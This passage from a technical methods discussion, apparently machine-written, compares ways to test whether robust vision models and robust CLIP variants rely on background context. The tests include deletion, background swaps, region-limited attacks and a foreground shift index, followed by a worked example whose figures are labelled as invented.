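$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A positive value means that bright pixels are more useful for classification than dim ones. For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative when k was below 40%. For robust networks, it was positive and rose with the training budget.

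A gradient map that highlights the background is therefore more informative when it comes from a robust network. In an ordinary network, the map may highlight a patch of grass only because sheep appear in that part of other pictures. The experiments covered small fully connected networks and ResNets, not transformers, and did not examine attention weights. The artificial background was also unrelated to the class, so the experiments don't show whether a robust network's map would highlight grass that usually appears with sheep.

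### Deleting and keeping regions

A deletion test removes pixels from the picture, starting with those that are brightest on the map. An insertion test adds them in the same order to a blank or noisy picture. If the background areas that are bright on the map supply the evidence, deleting them should quickly lower the probability of the predicted class. If the map is misleading, or the background patches only hold information copied from the sheep, the model can still recognise the visible sheep after the deletion, as in the masking test by Shi and colleagues.

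A fall in accuracy after masking is also hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues point out that accuracy may fall because the network was trained on ordinary pictures without masked regions, and not because the mask removed evidence. Retraining on masked pictures solves this problem, but the result then applies to a different network. Removing patches from a transformer causes another artefact because the attention weights must still add up to one. The remaining patches receive more weight, which can raise the score even if the missing patches contained useful evidence.

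The choice of filler can also affect the result of a deletion test. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) fills the holes with random noise that has the same average and spread of values as the picture. This disrupts the classifier less than solid black, but it may affect robust and ordinary models differently. Averaging independent noise over the 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 patch reduces its spread by a factor of 16. FARE's smooth kernels would therefore respond to the noise much as they do to flat grey, while ordinary CLIP could still respond to the speckle. White filler might attract FARE's first-layer attention. Anyone who runs a deletion test on a robust CLIP should use several fillers and trust only results that hold for all of them.

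### Testing whether a region is sufficient

Formby and colleagues use their noise to ask whether the highlighted region is enough for a correct prediction. A small network looks at the picture x and produces a mask M, with values near 1 for regions to keep and near 0 for regions to hide. The classifier receives

$$x_{\text{masked}}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot N$$

where N is the noise. The researchers train the mask network together with a ResNet-18 that classifies both the masked and the whole picture. The training favours correct answers and similar embeddings for the two versions, and smooth masks that hide part of the picture.

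The masks kept about half of the picture on average. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.0% with masked pictures and 69.8% with whole ones, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.2%.

For a robust model whose map highlights the background, the equivalent test would keep only the highlighted background in one version of the image and only the object in another. If the model can recognise the object from the background alone, context is a plausible explanation. But a sheep and a meadow may each be sufficient, and then the test doesn't show which one the model uses when both are present. Formby and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not fully describe how the classifier reaches its decision.

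Under joint training, the mask network could also encode the class in the position of the mask, because it sees the whole picture. It might, for instance, keep the top left corner for sheep and the bottom right for goats, and the classifier could learn this code even if neither corner contained any evidence. To apply the method to FARE, researchers should freeze FARE and train only the mask network. This would make such a code harder to establish and ensure that the result concerns FARE itself.

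### Swapping backgrounds

Replacing the background is the most direct test for reliance on context, and a large fall in accuracy supports that explanation. If the cause is instead filtering, copied information or a misleading map, accuracy should fall only slightly, because the object is still in the image. Moayeri and colleagues found larger falls in many robust convolutional networks than in ordinary ones.

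Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto ten scenes, such as a desert and a city. Their ordinary ResNet-18 got 57.2% right, 13 points below its accuracy on normal photographs, while their masked classifier lost 8 points. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, they did not test objects on backgrounds from the same class, so the loss of context may account for only part of the 13-point drop.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* also tests objects on black backgrounds and on paintings. Paintings offer less reliable clues to the class, so they help separate the effect of losing a useful background from the effect of adding a misleading one, though they are unfamiliar in other ways.

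Some of the lost accuracy may come from confusing similar classes, which caused many of CLIP's errors in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. In one example from Formby and colleagues, the ordinary network labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. Labelling it as a magpie would have reduced accuracy by the same amount, but the beach would have been a less likely cause. Researchers should therefore also count how many of the new wrong labels are classes that belong with the new background.

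Nie and colleagues did not run a background swap, and no one has published one on robust CLIP models, so it is not yet known how FARE and TeCoA would perform on this test.

### Damaging or attacking one region

Adding noise to the object or the background separately, as in the relative foreground sensitivity score, avoids cutting and pasting. If the model relies on context, noise in the background should reduce accuracy. But the test may miss this reliance because noise can leave useful cues intact, such as the green of a meadow. Robust models that average out fine detail may also tolerate noise in a region they need.

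Another option is to attack only one region. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, did this with photographs of 200 bird species. They used the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel value by one step out of 255, either on the bird or on the background. Their attack distance is the difference in error rates:

$$\mathrm{AD}=\big(1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{object attacked}}\big)-\big(1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{background attacked}}\big)$$

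The researchers compared standard convolutional networks with versions trained by their own method, which bases each class score on only the strongest positions in the final feature map. None of the networks had adversarial training.

| Network | Standard | Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.078 | 0.132 |

Attacks on the bird had a larger advantage over attacks on the background with Top-GAP than with standard networks. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude from the small advantage in standard networks that these networks concentrate equally on all pixels, but this doesn't follow because the two regions differ in size. If the bird fills a quarter of the picture and both attacks raise the loss equally, the average bird pixel is about three times as sensitive as the average background pixel. Attacking the same number of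 pixels in each region would be a fairer comparison.

Testing robust models would need a larger perturbation budget and an attack with many steps. On CIFAR-10, one Top-GAP network was 51.7% accurate after 20 steps of PGD but 31.3% accurate after 50, so a weak attack can make a region look more robust than it is.

The model may still rely on the background even when a strong attack on it fails, if the background contains a feature too large for a small perturbation to remove. Attacks on the bright background should also have little effect if the filtering explanation is correct, so this test works best alongside a background swap.

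### The foreground shift index

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FVG-PT*, a different group from the one behind CLIP Surgery, compare the model's class probabilities for the whole picture, $p_{\text{full}}$, with those for the object alone, $p_{\text{fg}}$. They outline the object with a segmentation model and set all other pixels to zero. The foreground shift index is

$$D_{\text{fg}}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{\text{fg}})=\sum_y p_{\text{full}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y)}{p_{\text{fg}}(y)}$$

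The index is zero if removing the background changes nothing. A model that relies on context should have a high index, while the other explanations predict a low one. These invented cases involve only two classes, sheep and goat, and the correct answer is "sheep":

| Role of the background | Probability of "sheep", whole picture | Object alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly matters | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
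| Needed for the right answer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Misleads the model | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The index is high whether the background helps or misleads the model, so researchers also need to check the probability of the correct class. Less confident models can get a low index because their probabilities have less room to change. This matters when comparing robust and ordinary models, which may differ in confidence. The black background is also an artefact, and it might affect FARE and ordinary CLIP differently.

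The index compares predictions, although the researchers describe it as a measure of attention. They tested ordinary CLIP, CoOp and FVG-PT on everyday objects and flowers. CoOp learns the wording of the class descriptions, and FVG-PT adds small networks after CoOp's encoders. Accuracy rose and the index fell from CLIP to CoOp, and again from CoOp to FVG-PT. CoOp doesn't alter CLIP's image encoder, so both models have the same attention weights for a given picture, even though the index differs. The further fall for FVG-PT is partly a result of its training, which pulls predictions for whole pictures towards those for the object alone. The index is more useful as a test of whether predictions depend on the background than as evidence about where a model attends.

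### Changing the model

Tests that change the picture can't easily distinguish a misleading attention map from object information copied into background tokens, since under both explanations the model needs only the object. Replacing late background tokens with their averages over many pictures, as proposed earlier, can distinguish them, because accuracy should fall if those tokens hold copied information but not if the map is misleading. Accuracy should also fall if the model relies on context, so researchers need the background swap to rule that out.

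Researchers could test whether attending to the background protects the model by forcing FARE's early attention onto the object, as suggested earlier, and attacking the altered model directly. R-Adapt's fixed attention output doesn't test this. If the location of the attention provides protection, the change should reduce accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy. As a control, researchers could force the same weights onto random patches, because any unusual attention pattern might disturb the later layers.

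Removing attention heads one at a time can miss their importance. Suppose two heads carry the same information, so that removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 30 points. Neither head would seem to matter when removed alone, but each would have a Shapley value of 15 points.

In the hybrids of CLIP and FARE, measuring the background gap after each replacement of a whole layer would show which modules change the model's reliance on context. Mismatched layers would probably lower accuracy on both same-class and random backgrounds, so the gap should be less sensitive to the mismatch than accuracy alone.

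### What each explanation predicts

These are the expected results for a model with a bright background map. "Loss" means a fall in clean accuracy.

| Test | Filtering | Copied information | Misleading map | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | Map changes | Map changes | Map may stay the same | Map changes |
| Delete the bright patches | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | Large loss |
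| Swap the background | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | Large loss |
| Add noise to the background | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | Loss if the noise hides the scene |
| Attack only the background | Little effect | Uncertain | Little effect | Depends on the size of the change needed |
| Compare with the object alone | Low index | Low index | Low index | High index |
| Average the late background tokens | Small loss | Large loss | Small loss | Large loss |
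| Force early attention onto the object | More errors under attack | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The table omits the explanation that the map is a failure, because that is a claim about what better training would achieve. To test it, researchers could train one model with a penalty for attention outside the object and another with the same penalty applied to randomly placed masks. If only the first became more accurate under attack or on new backgrounds, that would be a good reason to correct the map.

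### A worked example

Suppose two robust transformers produce the same attention maps on the same clean pictures. Both classify ImageNet-9 objects, for which guessing would be right about 11% of the time. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground share, relative to chance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy on same-class backgrounds | 80% | 80% |
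| Accuracy on random backgrounds | 78% | 61% |
| Accuracy with the object removed | 14% | 47% |
| Accuracy on same-class backgrounds with late background tokens averaged | 79% | 63% |

The location score is the same for both models and well below chance. The background swap is the natural next test because it needs no access to the models' inner layers. In that test, model A loses 2 points and model B loses 19.

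Model A's drop in accuracy when the backgrounds are swapped is small but probably real. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test pictures in each version. If the swap turned 4% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Even so, the model needs the background for very few pictures, and when the object is missing, it does little better than chance.

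The token test then checks whether model A collects information about the object from background patches. Averaging the tokens from those patches lowers accuracy by only 1 point, so copied information is unlikely to matter much. If accuracy had fallen to 65%, copying would have been the best explanation, because the background swap had already made reliance on context unlikely.

The remaining explanations are filtering and a misleading map. Suppose model A classifies 50% of images correctly under a direct attack. If forcing its early attention onto the object lowers this to 38%, while forcing it onto random patches leaves it at 49%, then moving the attention to the object has made the model easier to attack, and training the map back onto the object would be a mistake. If accuracy stays at 50% in both cases, the location of the early attention has little effect, and the map is a poor guide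 to the evidence the model uses.

Model B appears to rely on context. It classifies almost half of the pictures correctly without the object, and its accuracy falls 19 points when the background no longer matches. To test this diagnosis, researchers should check the errors that appear when the background changes. If most of them name the class that the new background came from, the background is probably the cause. If most are confusions between similar animals, pasting may have made the objects harder to recognise.

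A developer who retrains model B for use in unfamiliar places should repeat the swap, because retraining could improve the location score without changing the 19-point loss.

Researchers could test whether adversarial training caused the reliance on the background by repeating the swap on a control model fine-tuned without attacks. If the control loses 18 points, the attacks account for about 1 point of model B's loss, and the rest comes from the original model or the fine-tuning data. If the control loses only 4 points, adversarial training is the likely cause.
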